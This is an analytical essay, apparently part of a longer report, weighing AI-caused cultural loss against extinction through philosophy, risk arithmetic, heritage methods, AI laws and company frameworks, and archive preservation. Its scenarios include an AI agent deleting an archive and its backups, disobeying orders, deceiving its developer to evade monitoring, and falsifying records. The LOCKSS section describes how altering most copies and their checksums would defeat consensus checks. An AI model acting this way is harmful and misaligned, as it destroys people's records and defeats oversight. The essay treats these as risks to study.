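An existential catastrophe need not cause extinction, a distinction that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* describes as obvious but often overlooked. The survival of everyone in the archive disaster described at the start therefore does not rule out calling it existential. People also use the term in different senses. A Breton teacher who calls the loss of Breton an existential catastrophe may mean that it would end the Bretons as a distinct people. Bostrom could agree that it would and still not use his term for it, without either of them being wrong about Breton.

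Where to set the cut-off in Greaves's definition is another largely verbal question. A loss of 55% of the future's expected value is an existential catastrophe if the cut-off is 50%, but not if it is 90%. The loss is the same size either way, and anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it should care about its size.

Whether a cultural loss counts as an existential catastrophe affects priorities for people who follow Bostrom's *maxipok* rule, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under a strict version of the rule, a cultural loss that fell just short of one would matter only if it made an existential catastrophe more or less likely. Bostrom presents maxipok as a rule of thumb at best, and says that there are other moral ends. A funder who treated it as absolute could ignore a very large loss because it fell just outside the definition.

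People also disagree about whether survivors would recover from cultural loss, which is a question of fact rather than of how to define "existential catastrophe". The answer affects what to protect. Someone who expects survivors to create a new culture within a few centuries will worry most about whatever could stop them, such as a permanent regime or an AI system that controls what children learn. Someone who doubts that they would recover has more reason to fund archives, teachers and copies stored in many places. Bostrom notes that preserved information could make it easier to rebuild a civilisation.

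People also disagree about whether humans have to be the ones who continue culture. Bostrom and Ord count intelligent successors as part of humanity, so they might not see a catastrophe if AI systems with the right kind of minds went on making science and art after people stopped. Finneron-Burns thinks it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. She is discussing a world with no people left, but her reason, that it matters to us that our own kind does these things, also applies if people are alive but only watch AI systems do them. A foundation that accepted her reason would pay young people to learn the violin, while one that agreed with Bostrom and Ord would first want to know whether the AI systems could enjoy music.

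## How does cultural loss compare with extinction in a risk analysis?

A foundation with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on protecting culture and how much on preventing extinction. Risk analysts usually approach such choices by multiplying the probability of a disaster by its severity. Both numbers are very uncertain for cultural loss, but the calculation shows which assumptions affect the result most.

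### Parfit's three outcomes, and a fourth

In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit asks readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit believes most people see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. He thinks the second difference is very much greater, because extinction would also end all the history that could have followed. The Earth will stay habitable for a billion years or more. If that time were a single day, civilisation so far would take up only a fraction of a second.

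Cultural loss suggests a fourth outcome, in which nobody dies but everyone loses their cultural inheritance. Books, recordings and paintings disappear, and people forget their songs, stories, rites and all but one language. They still know how to farm, run a hospital and repair a power line. Without that knowledge many would die, and the case would start to resemble the war that kills 99%.

If we count only deaths, this fourth outcome ranks close to peace. Parfit's reasoning ranks it there too, as long as people can start again, because everything they have lost comes from history so far, which is a tiny fraction of the history humanity could have. Almost anyone would prefer it to the war that kills 99% of people, even if the roughly 80 million survivors of that war still had every library.

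If people could never build a new culture, the fourth outcome would be much closer to extinction. The arts and sciences that Parfit hoped for would never come, although people might still enjoy meals and friendships for a billion years. The Hear This Idea podcast page *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* suggests that nearly all of a global catastrophe's severity depends on its effects on the long-term future. By that standard, what people can do afterwards matters more than how much was lost.

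### Probability times size

The simplest way to compare cultural loss with extinction is to multiply the probability of each by the share of the future's value it would destroy. The probabilities below are illustrative.

If extinction has a 1% chance and would destroy everything of value, its expected loss is 1% of the future's value. If permanent cultural loss has a 5% chance, it weighs the same when it would destroy 20% of that value, because 5% of 20% is also 1%. In general, the two weigh equally when

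share destroyed by cultural loss = chance of extinction ÷ chance of cultural loss

Cultural loss would match extinction's expected loss of 1% of the future's value if it had a 2% chance of destroying half that value, or a 50% chance of destroying 2% of it.

The share of the future's value that a cultural loss destroys depends on how much worse it makes each life and how many lives it affects. Bostrom's most conservative estimate, which ignores space settlement and digital minds, is 10¹⁶ future lives of about a century each. He assumes that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which gives 10¹⁸ years of life.

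Suppose a cultural loss makes every life it affects 5% less good, so that twenty people together lose the equivalent of one whole life. The total depends on how long the loss lasts.

| How long the loss lasts | Lives affected | Equivalent in whole lives | Share of the future's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation (today's 8 billion people) | 8 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁸ | 0.000004% |
| 10,000 years | 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁹ | 0.00005% |
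| 1 million years | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.005% |
| 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5% |

Each person loses the same amount in every row, but the permanent loss is more than a million times larger than the loss that lasts one generation. A 5% chance of the permanent loss would be a quarter as serious as a 1% chance of extinction. The 10,000-year loss would be 20,000 times less serious than that extinction risk, even if it were certain. The result depends far more on whether people recover than on whether losing a culture makes life 5% or 10% worse.

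Bostrom similarly argues that inefficiency adds up to an enormous loss if it persists through an astronomically long future. He calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. By the same arithmetic, an equal cut in the risk of a cultural loss that permanently lowered the future's value by 5% would be worth at least 5 million lives.

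That result may be a reason to distrust the method. English spelling makes life slightly worse for many children. If it lasted a billion years, then by this method reforming it would be one of the most important causes in the world, but hardly anything people do now is likely to last that long.

Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes Bostrom's calculation at the start of a series on how such estimates become inflated. One questionable assumption is that humanity will otherwise survive for the full billion years. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out from other causes every thousand years, it could expect to last about another 100,000 years, and extinction now would mean the loss of about 10¹² lives instead of 10¹⁶.

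A shorter future does not change how extinction compares with a permanent cultural loss, because the harm from both shrinks by the same proportion. But it makes temporary losses matter much more relative to extinction. A loss lasting 10,000 years would affect nearly a tenth of humanity's expected future, instead of a hundred-thousandth.

It is also doubtful that small losses add up this way. According to the table, making one generation's lives 5% worse is as bad as 400 million deaths. Few people would agree to kill 400 million people to prevent that decline. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives can be added together, and the table extends this to fractions of lives. Someone who thinks that no number of small losses can outweigh a death would consider extinction worse than any cultural loss that left each person's life mostly intact, however long the loss lasted.

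### If future lives do not count

Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, says that the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future, and on whether each further period in which humanity flourishes adds less value than the one before. If later periods do add less value, cultural losses in the next few thousand years count for more than the table suggests, because they fall in the most valuable periods.

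Someone who counts only people alive today would rank cultural loss low, because most of the harm would fall on people not yet born. Extinction would kill up to 8 billion people, so a 1% chance of it equals 80 million expected deaths. A gradual cultural loss might make the lives of people who already have a language and an education only 1% worse. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss equivalent to 4 million lives, a twentieth as much.

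Many people instead think that creating extra people has no value, but that those who will exist anyway matter as much as anyone. On this view, the loss from extinction is still about 8 billion lives, because there would be no future people to deprive. But a permanent cultural loss would make 10¹⁶ lives worse, which by the figures in the table is more than 60,000 times as bad as extinction.

This view implies that a slightly duller world full of good lives is worse than an empty one, which is very hard to believe. Its defenders could avoid this result by appealing to the non-identity problem, which implies that the loss would leave nobody in the distant future worse off. But then the harm to distant generations would count for nothing, even if their lives were much poorer than the lives other people would have had. Defenders would need a further principle to avoid both results.

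### If culture has final value

Counting culture as valuable for its own sake makes less difference to the comparison with extinction than one might expect, because extinction would destroy most of culture too. Singing and teaching would end, and rain would soon get into museums and damage their collections. Stone carvings would last longer, which would matter to someone who agrees with G. E. Moore that beauty has value even when nobody sees it.

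Let the welfare of all future people be worth 100 units and existing culture be worth *K* units for its own sake. Extinction then costs roughly 100 + *K*. A cultural loss that destroys everything people have inherited, and makes all future lives 5% worse, costs 5 + *K*. As a share of the cost of extinction, this is

(5 + *K*) / (100 + *K*)

If *K* is 0, cultural loss is 5% as bad as extinction, and if *K* is 25, it is 24% as bad. The two risks weighed equally above when cultural loss was 20% as bad, which requires a *K* of about 19. Existing culture would have to be worth nearly a fifth as much as the welfare of everyone who lives in the next billion years. Cohen's argument for keeping valuable things gives no reason to choose a number that high.

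Someone who is unsure which moral view is right could average the views' estimates of the loss, weighting each by how likely she thinks that view is. Suppose she is 80% confident in a view on which permanent cultural loss destroys 2% of the future's value, and 20% confident in one on which it destroys 30%. The average is 7.6%. If cultural loss has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.38% of the future's value, compared with 1% for extinction. The two expected losses would be equal if she were about 64% confident in the second view.

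The average makes sense only if both views measure value in the same units, which is doubtful. It also lets whichever view assigns the largest values dominate. A person who is 99% sure that only the living count, and 1% sure that all 10¹⁶ future lives do, would act almost entirely on the second view, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

She could instead divide her budget according to her confidence and give 20% to archives. This may feel more comfortable, but it ignores how much good the money does. Bostrom thinks people clearly should take moral uncertainty into account, but he considers exactly how to do so an open question.

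### Culture without people

In the opposite of Parfit's world with an added cultural loss, people die out and machines keep human culture. For example, a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than people at almost everything, could kill everyone within a week but preserve every library. Its copies could go on speaking Breton to one another and adding verses to the old songs. The cultural record would survive, but living culture would still end with the last person, no matter how well the machines sang.

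If someone thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths, the libraries make no difference, because eight billion people have still died. The same person might see nothing wrong if the system had used honest arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and the last people had died peacefully in old age.

Someone who cares about future well-being needs to know whether machines that replace people can feel anything. Bostrom describes a future in which machine intelligence replaces people but isn't conscious. That future might be very wealthy and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He classes this as an existential catastrophe.

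If the machines were conscious and lived well, it would be less clear whether humanity had ended. Bostrom's broad definition of humanity would include them, and Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under these definitions, the machines could kill eight billion people without causing human extinction. An analyst who reports a "1% risk of extinction" therefore has to say whether the figure includes this outcome.

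The machines' archives would matter more to someone who worries about the dead. Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb, argued that extinction would make the dead die a second time, because nobody would remember them. Conscious machines that read Ringelblum's papers from the Warsaw ghetto might prevent this. Scheffler would still find a great deal missing, since much of what people value is things they do together, such as singing, dancing, telling jokes and holding family parties. These would end even if machines kept recordings of them.

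| What matters | People without their inherited culture | Machines with human culture, and no people |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering and early deaths | Bad only if the loss makes people suffer | As bad as any extinction with the same suffering and deaths |
| Future well-being | Depends on how much worse people live | Depends on whether the machines are conscious and live well |
| Existing works for their own sake | Very bad | Much less bad, because the works survive |
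| Human ways of life | Bad, but people can start new ones | Very bad, because these ways of life have ended |

### Making other disasters more likely

One of the most important ways a cultural loss could matter is by making a later catastrophe more likely. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a condition that does this a *risk factor*. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if everyone knew that no such war would happen. Since he puts the total risk at about 1 in 6, great-power war contributes more than a percentage point by his estimates.

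The same reasoning can be applied to cultural loss. Its contribution is

chance of the loss × (chance of catastrophe after the loss − chance of catastrophe without it)

If the loss has a 5% chance of happening and would raise the risk of a later extinction from 10% to 12%, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk of extinction. That is small compared with a 1% risk. But if the loss is temporary, this added risk could matter far more than the direct harm. In the earlier table, a 10,000-year loss destroyed 0.00005% of the future's value. Raising the chance of extinction by two percentage points would destroy 40,000 times as much in expectation.

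A false record can hide a danger. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Two pathologists secretly kept notes and tissue samples, which helped an international team establish in the early 1990s what had happened. For more than a decade, people who might have learned from one of the worst known accidents at a biological weapons site had a false official account. If the pathologists' notes had been on a computer, an AI system searching for files that contradicted the official account might have found them.

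Governments also rely on records to check each other's claims. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, international inspectors used old production records to judge whether it had declared all its enriched uranium. If any government could forge decades of consistent logs, such records would be much weaker evidence, and other countries would have more reason to keep their own weapons. People who have learned that many documents are fake may also distrust genuine ones, and ignore a real warning about a new disease.

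These examples fall far short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain for AI disasters in which a hazard has to cause real damage, spread, escape intervention and defeat attempts at preservation or recovery. They argue that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not establish the whole chain. Cultural loss could make several of these steps more likely, for instance by depriving survivors of manuals, but this does not show that it would lead to extinction.

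Losing knowledge could even make people safer. If an agent deleted every set of instructions for making a deadly virus, the world would probably be less dangerous. Bostrom writes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly raise or lower total existential risk by enough to matter more than the direct benefit. If the same is true of a large cultural loss, its most important effect would be on existential risk, and that effect could be good or bad. The direction is easier to predict for particular kinds of record. Honest reports of past accidents, for example, seem much more likely to prevent disasters than to cause them.

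### How conservators measure risk

Conservators have a more practical way of comparing risks to culture. Michalski and Pedersoli (2016), in *The ABC Method*, define a risk as the expected fractional loss of value to a heritage asset per unit of time. The asset can be a building, a site, a collection or part of one. The manual comes from the Canadian Conservation Institute and ICCROM, an intergovernmental organisation for the conservation of cultural property. Users give each risk three scores:

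- *A* is how often the event happens, or how long gradual damage takes to build up.
- *B* is how much of its value each affected item loses.
- *C* is how much of the asset's total value the affected items hold.

Each score goes up to 5, and one point means a tenfold difference. The sum of the scores is the magnitude of the risk. The maximum magnitude, 15, means losing everything within a year, so the expected share lost each year is 10 to the power of (magnitude − 15).

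Pedersoli, Antomarchi and Michalski (2016), in *A Guide to Risk Management of Cultural Heritage*, use the example of a museum in a historic house with only basic fire precautions. Statistics from several countries suggest that such a museum has a large fire about once every 300 years, so *A* is 2½. Much of the building and most of its contents would burn, so *B* is 5. The fire would affect all or most of the asset, so *C* is 5. These add up to a magnitude of 12½, which means an expected loss of about 30% of the asset's value per century.

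The guide gives a magnitude of 10½ to visitors stealing small objects, which makes that risk a hundred times smaller than fire. Storing documents in cardboard boxes that are not acid-free scores 7½, or 100,000 times smaller than fire. The comparison is useful because heritage organisations often neglect fire while worrying about boxes. If an AI agent wiped an archive's entire holdings once every 300 years, and no other copies existed, that risk would score 12½, the same as fire.

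The method can also identify risks to unwritten knowledge. Michalski and Pedersoli describe a historic village museum where only one employee knows the details of buildings moved to the site over the previous 30 years. His retirement turns out to be a serious risk, even though it would not damage the buildings. The Canadian Conservation Institute's *Risk management for heritage collections* offers software for such assessments.

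None of these scores can be converted into lives, because each measures a loss against the total value of a particular asset. Museum staff and other interested people first agree how to divide that value, using a chart called a "value pie". In the historic house, the building has 50% of the value, the museum collection 30% and the archive 20%. The total is always 100%, so a village museum and the Louvre would both score 12½ if each expected to lose everything once in 300 years.

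Converting the score into lives would require knowing how many lives the whole Louvre is worth, and the method has no step for working that out. Michalski and Pedersoli deal with danger to people separately, saying that fire protection for heritage cannot take priority over human safety. This rule limits what a museum may do to protect its paintings, but it doesn't set their value in lives.

Treating all human culture as one asset would create another problem, because somebody would have to decide how much of the total value each people's culture holds. If each people's share matched its share of the world's population, the culture of the two thousand Marubo would hold about 0.000025% of the value. The lowest *C* score in the guide stands for 0.003%, so the complete loss of Marubo culture would be too small to score. If the Marubo made their own assessment, the same loss would score 5.

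The method also treats an even chance of losing everything within 75 years as equivalent to a certain loss of half the value over the same period. Michalski and Pedersoli note that a risk-averse person would prefer the certain loss. There is good reason to share that preference for the world's cultural record, because people can use the surviving half to reconstruct some of the rest, whereas a total loss would leave them nothing to work from. Parfit's reason for caring so much about the last 1% of humanity is similar.

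Museums also plan over much shorter periods than philosophers do. Michalski and Pedersoli recommend a time horizon of 30 years for most situations. They give the example of a coloured object that will fade completely after ten years on display. Visitors during those ten years might want the museum to deal with the lighting first. Visitors a century later will see a faded object either way, so they would prefer the museum to guard against fire and theft. An analyst comparing AI risks must also choose a time horizon. Over 30 years, a deleted archive may look worse than the decline of a language that some parents have stopped teaching their children, but over 200 years the language may be the greater loss.

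### The missing probability

Neither Bostrom nor Ord gives a probability for worldwide cultural loss caused by AI. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% for all existential risk this century were fairly typical and relied heavily on subjective judgement. Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years. That figure covers permanent dystopias as well as extinction, so it could include a regime that rules by falsifying history, but he does not say how much of the 10% comes from such cases. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate even the probability of extinction.

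Lists of AI risks tend to split cultural loss among other categories. In Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis, it would count only as a step towards one of their three endpoints. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database first published in 2024 that classifies hundreds of risks from earlier frameworks, covers it more directly. It has one category for the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, which includes homogenisation, and another for the loss of a shared sense of reality. The deletion of archives has no category of its own and would probably fall under cyberattacks or unreliable systems.

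The 5% used in this comparison is therefore only an example. A real estimate would require at least the chance that a loss becomes worldwide and the chance that people then fail to recover. The second is especially hard to estimate because no past loss was worldwide.

A persuasive argument that permanent loss is almost impossible would not justify assigning it a tiny probability. Bostrom points out that the chance of a hidden flaw in an argument may be much larger than the risk it assesses. Suppose an analyst estimates the chance of permanent worldwide cultural loss at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that her reasoning is badly wrong. If the true risk in that case is 1%, the overall probability is about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times her estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that she is wrong.

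## Do laws and AI safety frameworks count cultural loss as a catastrophe?

Anyone who writes a rule telling AI developers to guard against catastrophe has to define "catastrophe", even if the philosophical question of what counts as one is unsettled. Recent rules mostly define it by the number of casualties and the amount of financial damage.

To see how the definitions treat culture, suppose a country stores its national archive digitally, and an AI agent built on one of the most powerful models deletes all of it, including the backups. Nobody is hurt. The government spends $50 million on new servers, a new catalogue and extra staff, but nobody can recover the documents.

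### Three American states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to one of two harms. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

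- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The deleted archive does not qualify under SB 53, because nobody was injured and the $50 million repair bill is a twentieth of the required $1 billion. The files count as property, which SB 53 defines as "tangible or intangible", but the definition gives no method for pricing documents that nobody has sold. The government's lawyers could argue that the lost records were worth more than $1 billion, and the developer's lawyers would point to the repair bill.

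Repair costs are a poor measure of this kind of loss. If paper originals had survived and staff could scan them again for $1.2 billion, the damage would exceed the threshold, even though readers would eventually get everything back. The permanent loss has a smaller repair bill because the documents can't be restored.

Suppose the agent wiped 21 such archives in one incident, at a total cost of $1.05 billion. The loss is large enough, but the agent's conduct must also match something on the list. If it broke into the archives, the deletion would probably be a cyberattack, a term SB 53 does not define. If it ignored an order to leave the files alone, it arguably evaded its user's control. If it had permission to delete files and misjudged which ones to delete, neither description fits well. The listed crimes include theft but not vandalism or arson, which are closer to what happened.

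New York and Illinois use almost the same words as California. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced an earlier term with California's "catastrophic risk". The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), has the same casualty and property thresholds and the same list of conduct as California's law, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The archive does not qualify under either law, for the same reason as in California.

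Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the auditors will check whether a company has followed the Act's rules on catastrophic risk, so they will have no particular reason to ask about archives.

A developer might still have to report the deletion if the agent hid it. All three laws cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent's deception met these conditions, the developer would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The duty would arise because the deception was evidence of other dangers, regardless of the archive's value.

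Developers are even less likely to report a falsified archive. The reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to believe one has occurred, and neither happens if the falsification goes unnoticed.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

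Losing a national archive plausibly harms society as a whole, and it could affect fundamental rights if people could no longer prove their citizenship or their title to land. The other conditions are harder to meet. A badly written script could also delete an archive, so the risk may not be specific to very capable models. Losing one archive is also not harm at scale, though the case would be much stronger if the same model managed dozens. The example arguably qualifies under the words "the society as a whole", but a company could reasonably disagree.

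The Act's definition of a *serious incident* also includes "serious harm to property", again without a minimum sum. Providers of models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents, and a $50 million loss looks serious. So the archive is more likely to count after an agent has deleted it than when a company is deciding which risks to prepare for.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to society as a whole, which could include cultural loss.

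OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, suggests that companies may leave that room unused. It serves as OpenAI's public summary for the Code and as its framework under California's law, and it covers only those four categories. Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four to falsifying records, since it includes campaigns to manipulate public opinion, but OpenAI describes its approach to that category as exploratory.

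### What the companies count

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act were based partly on frameworks that AI companies had already written for themselves. Some of the companies' thresholds are far higher than those in the state laws.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If that means at least $200 billion, losing the national archives of all 193 United Nations member states would reach only about a twentieth of the threshold, or $9.65 billion, assuming repair costs of $50 million each. Economic damage includes more than repair costs, so land disputes and unpaid pensions would add to the total, perhaps by a great deal. But the documents' value to historians, or for their own sake, would add nothing to it.

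The framework also has five criteria for choosing which dangers to track most closely. The loss of the archive fits one of them very well, since it is "instantaneous or irremediable". It fits another poorly, that the harm was out of reach with the tools of 2021, because a disgruntled administrator could have wiped an archive then. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the framework excludes persuasion, which might otherwise have covered false history.

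OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI was still using the framework's "Critical" rating, which it gave to a model built to find security flaws.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used figures like OpenAI's to explain catastrophic risk: thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The loss of the archive falls far short of both. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". These levels describe what a model can do, such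 as carry out cyberattacks, and an agent with permission to delete an archive needs no dangerous ability to do so. The loss could still arguably count as severe harm, since the phrase contains no figure.

| Rule | Does the $50 million archive count? | How a much larger loss could count |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | As more than $1 billion in property loss, if the agent made a cyberattack or evaded control |
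| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Arguably, as harm to society as a whole | The same way, more convincingly if one model served many archives |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably, as serious harm to property | The same way |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No | As economic damage in the hundreds of billions, most likely from a cyberattack |
| Anthropic, 2023 definition | No | As damage in the hundreds of billions |
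| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Probably not | As severe harm that followed from a dangerous capability, such as cyberattack |

### When destroying culture is the crime

Heritage law defines harm by what is destroyed. In 1933, Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, proposed an international crime of "vandalism", the destruction of a group's art and culture. He believed that persecutors could destroy a people by destroying its culture as well as by killing its members.

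The United Nations' first draft of the Genocide Convention, in 1947, included cultural genocide, with examples such as banning a group's language, systematically destroying its books, and destroying or scattering its historical documents. The last example would have covered a ruler who wiped a people's archive in order to end their existence as a group.

In October 1948 a committee of the General Assembly voted 25 to 16 to remove the article on cultural genocide from the draft Genocide Convention. Denmark's delegate argued that putting gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same treaty would show no sense of proportion. Some governments also had their own reasons to object. Canada, for example, was still funding its residential schools for Indigenous children when it opposed the article. The forcible transfer of a group's children was the only act from the cultural section that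 stayed in the treaty. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that attackers had deliberately destroyed the heritage of Bosnia's Muslims, but held that this did not by itself amount to genocide.

The 1954 Hague Convention protects cultural property during armed conflict. Its preamble describes damage to any people's cultural property as "damage to the cultural heritage of all mankind". The definition covers important collections of books, archives and reproductions, whatever their market value. It is less clear whether files that exist only on a computer qualify. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, records disagreement among its legal experts about whether cultural property has to be tangible.

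The International Criminal Court's first case entirely about cultural destruction concerned Timbuktu, in Mali. Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi belonged to an armed Islamist group that occupied the city in 2012, and he directed attacks on nine mausoleums and the door of a mosque. He pleaded guilty to a war crime and was sentenced in 2016 to nine years in prison, which the court later cut to seven. The sentencing judges regarded the crime as serious but said that crimes against property are generally less grave than crimes against people.

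In 2017 the court set his liability for reparations at €2.7 million. Damage to the buildings accounted for only €97,600. The judges put the community's economic losses at €2.12 million and its moral harm, including mental anguish, at €483,000. They also awarded a symbolic one euro each to Mali and to the international community, represented by UNESCO. The total is about a three-hundredth of the $1 billion that the American states require, though the court considered the crime grave enough for nine years in prison.

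### Why these rules need a culprit, and often a war

None of this would apply to the agent that deleted the archive, because the International Criminal Court tries only human beings. Prosecutors normally have to prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge, and genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such. These conditions make sense for deciding whom to send to prison, but no one meets them when the loss is an accident. A general who ordered an agent to erase an occupied country's archive could be guilty in the same way as one who ordered soldiers to burn it, but an engineer who gave the agent too many permissions would almost certainly not be guilty.

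Another reason the charge against al-Mahdi would fit badly is that it concerned attacks on buildings and historic monuments, whereas deleting an archive's files leaves the building intact.

The Hague Convention deals mainly with war because it was a response to the looting and bombing of the Second World War. In peacetime, governments have preferred to keep control of the heritage on their own territory. The Genocide Convention applies in peace as well as war, so a ban on cultural genocide could have been the main peacetime rule had it stayed in the text. Prosecutors can sometimes treat attacks on a group's culture as persecution, a crime against humanity that doesn't require armed conflict, but they must show that the attacks were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. After the Taliban blew up the Bamiyan Buddhas in Afghanistan in 2001, UNESCO's member states adopted a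 non-binding declaration against the intentional destruction of heritage, including in peacetime.

UNESCO's work on AI deals with culture directly but sets no threshold of harm. Its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* encourages governments to assess how translation systems and voice assistants affect languages, and warns that endangered languages could disappear if people use them less. In 2025, an independent expert group reporting to UNESCO urged governments to make culture part of AI policy, with attention to cultural diversity and creators' rights. Such recommendations can address slow losses that involve no crime or single incident, but governments are free to ignore the recommendations.

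### Should the thresholds be wider?

The argument for keeping the thresholds as they are is that people can check them. A developer, a regulator and a judge will usually agree on whether more than 50 people were hurt, but they could argue for years about whether a nation's memory had been seriously harmed. When California's officials review which models and companies SB 53 should cover, the law already requires them to consider whether a definition is simple to apply and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer may also face penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would be unfair if it were unclear what the term included.

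A narrow definition of catastrophe may still lead to precautions that protect archives. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, which also keeps them from reaching online archives during training. This helps less once an archive buys the finished model and gives it access to its collections.

Death tolls and repair bills are easy to check, but they leave out what makes an archive irreplaceable. Lawmakers also chose the thresholds and have changed them before. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the final figure, according to a California Assembly analysis. Lowering the property threshold to $50 million would bring the archive closer to qualifying, but it would also cover many ordinary business failures.

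A list of protected collections might work better than a monetary threshold. A 1999 protocol to the Hague Convention already gives enhanced protection to listed property of the greatest importance to humanity. Legislators could count the permanent loss of, for example, half of any collection on a national heritage register as a catastrophe. A court could check that without deciding what the collection was worth. But governments draw up these registers, and a government that dislikes a minority can leave that minority's archive off. A list of collections would also not protect a language that parents stop speaking to their children, and the words "single incident" exclude that kind of loss regardless of its monetary value.

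Officials in New York and Illinois will be able to suggest changes to their states' laws in annual reports, which must include any recommended amendments. New York's reports begin in January 2028, and the first Illinois report is due by January 2029. California's review covers the definitions of models and developers but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

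## What would limit the loss, and could AI preserve more than it destroys?

Few of these rules require anyone to protect an archive, so libraries, companies and communities provide most of the protection voluntarily.

### Libraries that check one another's copies

LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is software that libraries use mainly to preserve academic journals. Each library keeps a full copy on its own machine, and the machines regularly compare what they hold. CLOCKSS, an archive that publishers and libraries run jointly on this software, describes the procedure:

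1. One machine, the poller, picks a batch of files at random and invites a random sample of the other machines to vote on it. It sends each voter a fresh random number.
2. Each voter adds a random number of its own. For every file in the batch, it then calculates a *hash* of the two numbers and the file together. A hash is a short string of characters that comes out completely different if the data change at all.
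3. The voters return their hashes, and the poller does the same calculation on its own files.
4. If one of the poller's files is missing or disagrees with the consensus, the poller fetches a copy from a voter in the majority and checks that the new copy agrees.

The random numbers make a hash saved from an earlier poll useless, so every machine has to read the whole file again for each poll. In about 2014 CLOCKSS had 12 machines. Each machine polled every batch about once every 100 days, so one of them checked any given batch roughly every eight days.

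The slow pace is partly deliberate. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warns that quick, automatic repair will also spread corrupted files quickly, which is how the backups failed in the archive scenario. LOCKSS repairs a file automatically only when the consensus is overwhelming. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* gives the example of a poller that disagrees with 80% of the votes, so it treats its own copy as corrupt.

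If an AI agent altered two of the 12 copies, the other machines would outvote them, probably within months. If it altered ten at once, along with the checksums saved on those machines, the two unaltered copies would lose the vote and the system would overwrite them with the false version. The agent would need access to ten machines that no single administrator controls. But all of them run LOCKSS software, so a single flaw in it could compromise them all. The polls also don't check whether an article was accurate when the journal published it, and they cover only what libraries have chosen to put in.

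### Film, ceramic and nickel

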